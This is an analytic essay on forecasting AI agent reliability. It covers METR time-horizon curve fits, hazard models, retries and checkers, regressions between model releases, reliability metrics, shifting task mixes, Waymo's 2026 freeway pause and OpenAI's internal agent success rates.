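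If an agent's 50% horizon is 60 minutes, its 99% horizon under a constant hazard is 60 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 0.87 minutes, or about 52 seconds. Under a Weibull model with a shape parameter of 0.6, the 99% horizon is 60 × 0.0145^(1/0.6) minutes, or about 3 seconds, where 0.0145 is the same ratio of logarithms. Under the log-logistic model, it is 60/99 minutes, or about 36 seconds.

The Weibull and log-logistic columns almost agree at 20% success but differ twelvefold at 99%. The difference at 99% was twentyfold in the fits that Ord compared. He slightly preferred the Weibull because he considered it more plausible in advance, but concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

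The choice of curve can move a forecast by years. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons double about every seven months. If that continues and the curve keeps its shape, the delay between the 50% horizon reaching an hour and the 99% horizon reaching an hour is 3.6 years under a constant hazard, 3.9 years under the log-logistic, and 5.9 years under the Weibull. The web version of Ord's first paper, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), shows that the curve keeps its shape only if the hazard falls by the same factor at every point in a task.

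Some of the twelvefold difference comes from the chosen parameters, because the two curves already have different 80% horizons. A Weibull curve that matches the log-logistic at both 50% and 80% has a κ of 0.82 and a 99% horizon of 20 seconds. The 99% horizons then differ by less than a factor of two, but the curves are also much harder to distinguish with data.

### Why the data cannot choose a curve

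METR tested several curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on the omitted family. The Weibull and the log-logistic did about equally well. A log-logistic with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that the differences between models' fitted slopes are largely noise.

Differences in slope between the models' fitted curves greatly affect their estimated 99% horizons. In Zhao's fits, the 50% horizon is 664 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 218 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro. Extending each model's own curve gives a 99% horizon of 20 seconds for Opus 4.6 and 2.3 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro. With a shared slope of 1, the order reverses, and the 99% horizon is 6.7 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 2.2 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro.

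Distinguishing the two matched curves for the one-hour agent would take many more easy tasks. On 20-second tasks, the curves predict failure rates of 0.56% and 1%. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 2,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the task length where the Weibull predicts 99.9% success, it needs about 9,000. Even the two unmatched curves in the table, which differ much more, require about 120 tasks of around 36 seconds. The suite used by Kwa and colleagues had only 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less.

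Eight runs of one task give much less information than one run of each of eight tasks, because repeated runs tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that the agent always succeeded or always failed in 83% of sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, with success rates given by METR's curve, this would have happened in only about 60% of sets. Grading errors can also hide small differences in failure rates. For example, wrongly failing 0.5% of correct answers makes a failure rate of 0.56% look like 1.06%.

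The true success rate may also have a ceiling below 100%, which neither formula allows for. METR tried a log-logistic that never rises above 99.5%, on the grounds that agents occasionally fail even trivial tasks, and it predicted the held-out results about as well as the others. With β = 1, it gives the one-hour agent a 99% horizon of 18 seconds and no 99.9% horizon.

Very short tasks also involve a different kind of work from longer ones. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between single-step questions, which all took under a minute, and longer tasks. Testing an agent on thousands more quick questions could show how often it fails them, but not necessarily how often it fails in the first 20 seconds of a day-long task.

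### Task length is not time at risk

METR's curves compare different tasks and use only whether each run succeeded, whereas a medical survival study follows the same patients and records when each one dies. METR describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty rather than of the time an agent spends on it, and agents typically finish several times faster than people. A "minute" in these models is a minute of human work, so the hazard per minute can't be observed by timing an agent.

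The apparent fall in the hazard could therefore come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on the hard tasks and five hours on the easy ones. The hazard is constant within each task.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.5% | 87.1% | 49.8% |
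| 2 hours | 1.6% | 75.8% | 38.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 66.0% | 33.1% |

The longer tasks that the agent completes are almost all easy ones, so reading the last column as a survival curve is misleading. It would suggest that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, with half the runs failing in the first hour, 22% of the remainder in the second and 14% of the rest in the third.

Ord's 2025 paper raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao proved that it applies to any log-logistic curve with β at or below 1 and any Weibull curve with κ at or below 1, because some mixture of constant hazards reproduces each curve exactly. The hazard within individual tasks could even be rising. If tasks vary in difficulty by the same amount at every length, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 is compatible with any within-task shape of 0.6 or above, including shapes above 1, where the hazard rises. Hamilton's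 estimates therefore cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works.

The number of risky steps may also grow more slowly than the length of the task. Arbuzov (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argues that a language model's long outputs depend on a few key decisions, so success need not decay exponentially with length. For example, if key decisions are equally risky throughout the task and their number grows with length to the power 0.6, the success rate follows a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

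Human time is also an uneven guide to difficulty. In a reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Read as a survival curve, this would mean that agents almost never fail between minute 2 and minute 30. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) applies the same kind of logistic fit to labor-market tasks, counting an answer as a success if a worker would accept it without edits. It reports a nearly flat relationship between success and task length, and suggests that the slope may reflect how many steps depend on earlier ones. If so, a long task made of separate pieces would be no riskier per piece than a short one. METR excludes such tasks from its suite and counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

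### What repeated runs can add

Zhao's method separates the two explanations by running each task twice. In the mixture example, the agent passes both runs of a one-hour task 38.7% of the time on average, exactly as often as it passes a single run of a two-hour task. The rates match because, with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, whatever the mix of tasks. The agent is more likely to pass two one-hour runs than one two-hour run if the hazard rises within tasks, and less likely if it falls.

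Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. In the first version of the task suite, five models, including o3 and GPT-5, had 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. Their chance of passing a task twice equalled their chance of passing once on a task 1.2 to 1.35 times as long. Under a constant hazard, the second task would be twice as long. The 95% intervals excluded a constant or falling hazard for all five models. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's figures, which Zhao cites, show a similar pattern. The single-run 50% horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times the length at which four runs all succeed half the time, compared with four times under a constant hazard.

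The estimated rise in the hazard could mean that agents become more likely to fail as they work, but it may only reflect which tasks they know how to do. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others, Zhao's model estimates an infinitely steep rise in the hazard, even though the agent's risk doesn't change during a run. METR's data partly fit this pattern. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

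The result also depends on how METR obtained the task lengths. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the second version of the suite that people had completed under timed conditions, the intervals included a constant hazard for all ten leading models. The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as risky as a one-hour task. METR never runs the same task at two lengths, so its data can't be used to check this. Zhao proposes cutting individual tasks off at several points and running each version repeatedly, which would measure the change in risk directly.

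### What retries and checks do to the curve

Ord models a task as a chain of steps, assuming that any mistake is fatal and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. An agent that gets each step right with probability p then completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues derive this rule in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), but they found in experiments that step accuracy changes over a long task and that models may also correct their mistakes.

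These two departures affect the hazard in opposite directions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds moderate evidence that one error makes later errors more likely, though some of the effect may come from harder tasks producing more errors throughout. Recovery lowers the hazard, and agents seem to have become better at it. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 model to repeated failed actions, but only 2 of 32 by the later o1.

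Checking each step does not by itself change the curve's shape. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the step accuracy that results:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

The checker catches a share c of the errors, and the agent fixes a share r of those. The checker also flags a share f of correct steps, and the agent's attempted correction breaks a share b of those. If c = 0.8, r = 0.75, f = 0.05 and b = 0.2, an agent that gets 95% of steps right improves to 97%, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to 74%. Checking lowers the hazard, which stays constant from step to step.

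The same checker would harm a better agent. At 99% step accuracy, the agent makes few errors for the checker to fix, but the checker still breaks 1% of the correct steps. Step accuracy drops to 98.6%, and the chance of completing ten steps falls from 90% to 87%. A forecaster who assumes that checking always divides the failure rate by the same factor will therefore be too optimistic about future agents. With a good enough checker, agents can complete very long chains of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a million-step task that a system completed by breaking it into small pieces and controlling errors in each one. Even a 50% chance of finishing a million steps requires fewer than one uncorrected error per million.

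Retrying whole tasks changes how the failure rate depends on task length. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a constant hazard, gets three independent tries at each task and can always recognize a correct result. It fails only if all three tries fail, so its failure rate on short tasks grows with the cube of their length. Its 99% horizon rises from 52 seconds to 21 minutes, while its 50% horizon only slightly more than doubles.

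Repeated tries at the same task are not independent, as the unanimous runs show. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of its tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. A single try succeeds on 50% of tasks overall. At least one of three tries succeeds on 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if every try were an independent coin flip. Checks have a similar weakness, because a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first will approve them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends counting independent sources of evidence rather than votes.

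Retries can also cause failures. The refund agent might send a payment, receive a timeout error even though the payment went through, and send it again. This could pay the customer twice, whereas a similar retry in a coding test would be harmless. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a simple remedy, in which the software checks whether the action has already taken effect before it lets the agent retry. The check improved reliability without any change to the language model.

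## Reliability trends from one AI model to the next

Reliability growth models assume that a repair removes one fault and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, as when developers add a check that stops an agent from paying the same refund twice. Replacing the agent's AI model is a bigger change, because the new model was trained differently and nobody can list which of the old model's faults it still has. Yet the best-known trends in agent performance compare successive AI models, using release dates in place of test hours.

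### Is a new model a repair?

Pan and colleagues count retraining as a repair, but in a reliability growth model, improvement comes from fixing observed failures. METR keeps most of its test tasks private, so developers of the next AI model can't fix the previous model's failures on those tasks one by one. The next model does better because developers trained it longer, on better data or with new methods.

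METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents had more trouble carrying out long sequences of actions than performing single steps. An AI model that handles long sequences better will fail less often on thousands of tasks at once, even if nobody has diagnosed any particular failure. The number of failures seen so far is therefore a poor guide to how many remain, and AI agents have no equivalent of the fault counts in the Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models.

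A new model can also fail at things the old one did well. Let f be the old model's failure rate, r the share of its failures that the new model avoids, and g the share of its successes that the new model gets wrong. The new failure rate is

f′ = f(1 − r) + (1 − f)g.

Suppose each release fixes half of the tasks the previous model failed (r = 0.5) and breaks 2% of the tasks it passed (g = 0.02). With these invented values, a failure rate of 20% falls to 11.6%, 7.6%, 5.6% and 4.7% over four releases, and never gets below g/(r + g), or 3.8%. A forecaster who saw only the first two releases and assumed the same average percentage decline would continue would expect a failure rate of 2.9% after four releases and less than 1% after seven.

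To estimate r and g separately, an evaluator has to run both models on the same tasks and count the tasks where the newer model does worse as well as those where it does better. In its March 2026 note, METR compared Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass. Opus 4.6 did better on five of them, and the success rate rose from zero to 100% on one and from zero to 83% on another. The comparison gives some idea of r but not of g, because it leaves out every task that Opus 4.5 always passed.

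Release dates are also a poor substitute for exposure, because more testing can expose faults but the passage of time alone cannot. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the horizons' exponential growth over time is a purely empirical finding. Extrapolating this growth assumes that developers will keep adding computing power, data and ideas fast enough to produce the same proportional gains. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* questions this assumption and predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

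As with growth models, the definition of failure, the budget and the test tasks must stay the same across releases, and the tasks must resemble the work that the forecast covers. A growth curve can still describe the period between two model replacements, when a company fixes problems in its agent's prompts, tools and checks. The company has to start a new curve after each replacement, because instructions that prevented the old model's mistakes may not help the new one.

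### The horizon trend

Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's January 2026 revision, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, put the doubling time at 4.3 months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some that require judgment.

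Much of the drop from 7 months to 4.3 comes from the choice of period, because the longer figure is an average going back to 2019 and the shorter one describes recent models. The 2025 paper already included evidence that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months in 2024, but it was based on only six data points. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra still found slightly fewer than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025.

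Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* independently found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal company data contradict the trend.

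A forecaster can turn a horizon trend into a failure-rate trend by fixing the task length. On METR's log-logistic curve with β = 1, each doubling of the horizon halves the odds of failure at every task length. An agent that fails half of its one-hour tasks will fail 33% of them after one doubling, 20% after two, 11% after three and 1% after 6.6. With the Weibull curve from the previous section (κ = 0.6), reaching 1% takes about ten doublings.

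| Doubling time | Growth per year | Years from 50% to 99% success, log-logistic | Years from 50% to 99% success, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 nearly halves the wait. But for any of these doubling times, the wait is about 50% longer under the Weibull curve than under the log-logistic, and METR's data aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

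### 80% horizons

These conversions assume that the success curve keeps its shape as AI models improve, so that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, and expects the same at higher success rates. The published figures for individual models fit this pattern less closely. The next table uses METR's estimates, including those for o3 and GPT-5 that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out.

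| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | 42 minutes | about 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 10 |

From the first row to the last, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, while the 80% horizon grew between four- and fivefold. If that difference is real, agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones, and the waits in the previous table are too short.

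The apparent increase in the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon may not be real. The table's rows mix two versions of METR's task suite, and the last row is particularly sensitive to Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks, which raise its 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon. In the March note, most of the reasonable alternatives to METR's method lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raised their 80% horizons, by as much as 100%. Applying both of those maximum changes to Opus 4.6 would reduce its ratio to about 3.

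The version that best predicted held-out results, by a small margin, gives every AI model the same slope. This fixes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so their trends are identical by construction and the 80% horizon can't lag. Whether 80% horizons appear to lag therefore depends on a modelling choice.

### Four trend lines through the same data

Even with the horizons settled, a forecaster has to decide how to extend them. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Exam designers use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. The chance of success is

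P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the AI model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of human time, but two tasks of the same length can differ.

The reanalysis then models ability as a function of release date, using four curve shapes. A straight line means the horizon doubles at a steady rate, with a fitted doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). A quadratic makes the doublings come increasingly fast. A power law can speed up or slow down, and in this fit it speeds up. A saturating curve levels off.

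All four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting data points left out of the fit differ by at most about six points, which is too little to choose between them. Their forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years are much further apart. (Some forecasters treat 125 years as the horizon at which AI could take over coding entirely.)

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
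|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The ranges are 95% intervals, each conditional on its own curve being right. For a one-month horizon, the dates from the three growing curves differ by ten months. For a 125-year horizon, they differ by more than two and a half years, and the saturating curve gives no date at all. The reanalysis also included a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data didn't help determine it.

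Thomas Kwa of METR, the lead author of the 2025 paper, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. The updated reanalysis includes all the data, and its scores are even closer together, within about three points. The longer record also has a bend around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

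METR favors steady doubling because it fitted the data through March 2025 much better than either linear growth in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. That sensitivity would make an S-curve's forecasts unreliable, but it isn't evidence that growth will continue.

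### The dispute over 80% success

According to the reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are also about ten times too long. This claim depends on what "80% success" means when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. It can mean that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length (the "typical" horizon), or that it succeeds on 80% of tasks of that length picked at random (the "marginal" horizon).

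An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1 has a typical 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If half the tasks of every length are two units of log-odds harder than average and half are two units easier, the agent succeeds on 97% of the easy 30-minute tasks but only 35% of the hard ones, an average of 66%. Its average success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. At two hours, the effects of the hard and easy tasks cancel out, so the typical and average 50% horizons are the same.

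The reanalysis estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Both sides of the dispute agree that the marginal figure is the relevant one for someone giving an agent a random task.

Kwa objected to the description of METR's method as typical. METR fits its curve to every run of every task, without estimating an average difficulty for each length, so hard tasks already lower the curve. The author accepted this correction but did not agree that it makes METR's figure marginal. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gives 110 minutes under the typical definition and 5 minutes under the marginal one, and METR's figure of 42 minutes is between the two. Kwa argued that the correct marginal figure should be higher than METR's, because errors in the human times make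 METR's curve too flat.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and also used the marginal definition. His 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. He guessed that the reanalysis treats errors in the task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Many of the lengths are expert estimates, and by Barry's count people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. If an expert estimates four hours for a task that takes one, the task will look easy for its length even if its difficulty is ordinary for a one-hour task. Barry separated tasks with estimated times from those with measured times and used only the measured ones to define the horizon.

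Using the same definition and much the same data, one model puts the 80% horizon at roughly an eighth of METR's figure and another puts it at roughly twice that figure. Barry's explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole difference. The researcher who did the reanalysis agreed that modelling the human times properly could change the answer, but said the public data contain too little information about those times to do so.

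Switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the forecast dates less than one would expect from the argument. With steady doubling, the one-month horizon at 80% success moves from February 2029 to October 2030. This 20-month delay is somewhat longer than the "~1 year" in the post's summary. On the quadratic curve, the delay is 11 months.

### How errors in the horizons affect the trend

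An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor only shifts the forecast date. In its March note, METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. At a 4.3-month doubling time, a factor of two shifts the date by 4.3 months. ErnestScribbler calculated that if human completion times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date by about five months at the same doubling time.

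Errors that grow with the AI model's ability are a bigger problem. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts take a time within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. Errors this large tend to inflate the newest models' 50% horizons. When METR capped task lengths at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, while those of older models changed less.

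Suppose the newest model's horizon is 30% too high, and the error shrinks steadily to zero for models two years older. Correcting it would lengthen a 4.3-month doubling time to about 4.6 months, a 7% change, which is in line with the changes of less than 10% that ErnestScribbler found. Estimates of past doubling times are therefore fairly robust, at least compared with estimates of any particular horizon or forecasts of the curve's future shape.

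The doublings may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When they plotted the AI models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time, the rescaled plot was almost identical to METR's. The steady upward line may therefore reflect growth in ability on an abstract scale, with the conversion to hours as a separate and less reliable step.

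That conversion matters for any forecast beyond the 30-hour limit of the task suite those studies used. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to get harder at the same rate. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, horizons could jump from a week to a month with little change in the agents, but if they are much harder, the trend could stall while the agents keep improving. Comparing November's 3.6 months with the earlier figures requires the same caution, because the new, longer tasks may have changed the scale as well as extended it.

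### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

METR's trend follows the average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents had also become more dependable, using four properties that safety engineers care about. They ran 15 AI models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had verified, excluding 24 that contained errors.

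Consistency combines three measures, each taken over five runs of every task. The first is whether the outcome is the same each time, scored with the (2p − 1)² formula. The second is whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and the third is whether its cost and running time stay steady.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones. The researchers make tools fail at random 20% of the time, rename or reorder data fields, and rephrase each instruction five ways. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers cap the score at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under altered conditions.

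To measure predictability, the researchers have each agent state its confidence c after finishing a task. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. They also separately report two components of the score, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence, and discrimination means that it is more confident on its successes than on its failures. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which tasks to check.

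Safety is 1 minus the chance of breaking a rule times the average severity of the violations, which another AI model judges. The researchers leave it out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three, because an average could hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too. An agent that commits a severe violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4%.

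The slight overall improvement in reliability was uneven, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The final version of the paper includes newer AI models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and they improved in some respects but not others:

| | Result for recent models |
|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | Still low, with no reliable gain across both benchmarks |
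| Robustness to tool faults and format changes | Near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rephrased instructions | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Noticeably better, especially in Claude models |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench; no clear gain on GAIA, and worse in some of the newest models |
| Safety | Far fewer violations, most often wrong charges or refunds |

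The drop in discrimination on GAIA is direct evidence that a newer model can lose an ability. Smaller models were also often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, and so vary more from run to run. Neither result fits a growth curve, which treats each release as the old system with fewer faults.

These scores can stay flat while the failure rate falls quickly. Suppose an agent always passes 50% of its tasks, always fails 30%, and passes the remaining 20% half the time. It fails 40% of runs, and its outcome consistency is 0.8. If its successor always passes 70%, always fails 10%, and still passes the remaining 20% half the time, the failure rate halves to 20%, but consistency stays at 0.8. The unpredictable tasks now cause half of all failures instead of a quarter. So METR's trend and this one don't contradict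 each other, but a company deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work would draw different conclusions from them.

Reliability and accuracy must eventually converge, because an agent that passes every task on every run is perfectly consistent. Higher accuracy alone also raises the predictability score. An agent that always states its true average success rate scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.99 if it is 99%, even though it never distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but the measures become less independent as failures become rare.

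### The three-year projection

Rabanser and colleagues reject the projection of full reliability in about three years, which comes from extending a straight line through the overall scores. Their results show why such a line would mislead.

A straight-line forecast of the overall score can mislead, partly because the score averages parts that improve at different rates, and each part stops at 1. For example, an agent that scores 0.9 for robustness, 0.8 for predictability and 0.7 for consistency has an average of 0.8. If the first two rise by 0.1 a year and consistency doesn't change, the average rises by 0.067 in the first year, and a straight line reaches 1 after three years. But robustness reaches its maximum after one year and predictability after two, so the average then stays at 0.9 until consistency improves. Most of the real models are already near the maximum for robustness to tool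 faults, so further gains there can raise the overall score only slightly.

Extrapolating from the two benchmarks would also give very different dates, since the trend on GAIA is nearly flat. The τ-bench subset has only 26 tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also tested a single agent design on each benchmark, and a different design might have a different trend.

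An agent could get a perfect score of 1 for consistency, robustness and predictability and still fail 10% of its jobs. This would happen if it failed the same jobs every time, in the same way and at the same cost, however the customer phrased the request, and reported zero confidence on those jobs and full confidence on the rest.

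## When the conditions of use change

An agent's failure rate can rise even if the agent doesn't change. If an agent always fails at the same kinds of jobs, and these make up a tenth of its work, it will fail more often when they become a larger share of what customers send it.

What has changed is the operational profile, the mix of tasks and conditions that a system meets in use. The overall failure rate is a weighted average over those conditions:

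F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where wᵢ is the share of use that falls under condition i and fᵢ is the failure rate under that condition. Developers lower the f's by making repairs. The w's depend mostly on other people, such as the customers who choose what to ask for and the managers who choose where to offer the service. A trend fitted to F alone can't separate the two.

### Better at everything, worse overall

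In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, the refund agent handles routine and disputed requests. By the second season, the developers have halved its failure rate on both, but customers have noticed that it can handle disputes and now send it four times as many of them.

| | Requests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First season, routine | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| First season, disputed | 100 | 10 | 10% |
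| First season, all | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Second season, routine | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Second season, disputed | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Second season, all | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% |

The overall failure rate rises by a fifth, an example of Simpson's paradox. With these failure rates, the overall rate rises whenever disputes make up more than 31% of the second season's requests. A growth curve fitted to the totals would show the agent getting worse.

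The human failure rate that the agent must match also changes with the mix of requests. If clerks fail on 1% of routine requests and 4% of disputed ones, they fail on 1.3% of the first season's requests and 2.2% of the second's. The agent has therefore almost caught up with them. A forecaster who measured the clerks only in the first season and kept 1.3% as the target would conclude that the agent had fallen further behind.

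### Why the work tends to get harder

A system's operational profile changes as it succeeds. A company whose self-driving cars do well on familiar streets sends them to new ones, and people who trust an agent with small jobs try it on bigger ones. If customers always give an agent harder tasks until it fails on, say, a fifth of them, its failure rate will stay at a fifth however much it improves.

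OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes such a shift among the company's own researchers, who delegated longer and higher-level tasks to coding agents over the year. OpenAI also expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate, as agents take over the rest.

The mix of tasks can also get easier as people learn which jobs not to give an agent. Both shifts can happen at the same company in the same year, so a forecaster can't assume that tasks will get harder or easier overall.

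### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo had extended its driverless service from city streets to freeways, but California barred its driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said the events caused no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

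Cities have construction too, so an earlier log of how the cars handled coned-off lanes there could have given some warning by showing how often they misread them. It could not have shown how the cars would behave at freeway speed, with different signs and fewer places to stop. A crash count would have missed these events because none of them was a crash. That is one reason Waymo's favorable overall crash record is consistent with the freeway bar.

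Miles are also a poor unit of exposure for this kind of failure. Suppose a car meets a freeway closure once in 50,000 miles and mishandles one closure in ten (both figures are invented). A company that tests for 400,000 freeway miles will meet about eight closures and has a 45% chance of seeing no failures. If it then opens a service that drives five million freeway miles a year, it should expect ten failures a year, even though the cars are no worse than they were in testing. The test miles included too few closures to show how often the cars mishandle them.

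Such failures also tend to come in groups. Waymo's cars share their software, so a road closure that confuses one car can confuse every car that takes that road the same night. Growth models treat failures as independent, but several cars entering the same closure are closer to one failure than to several.

The pause will distort any trend that includes it. Taking the cars off freeways removes freeway failures from the total the same day, whether or not anyone has fixed their cause. When freeway rides resume, those failures will return at the old rate unless the repairs work.

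### Agents at work inside AI companies

For agents, the nearest equivalent of leaving the test track is work inside the companies that build them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes a report that OpenAI published on November 18. OpenAI estimated that agents completed without human intervention 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

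The mix of tasks changed over those months, so better agents and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Moving ten percentage points of the work from that kind of coding to checks would raise the overall success rate by 5.4 points. Explaining the whole rise from 23% to 46% would take a shift of about 43 points. That is a large shift, but some movement of this kind did occur, since OpenAI's September report lists monitoring runs and technical help among the uses that grew most after January.

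The September report also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished alone were less than half of all successes, so more than 70% of tasks succeeded with or without help. The failure rate would then be 65% if help counts as a failure and under 30% if it doesn't.

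OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the September outcomes and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The remaining sessions probably overrepresent easily checked work, on which agents tend to do best.

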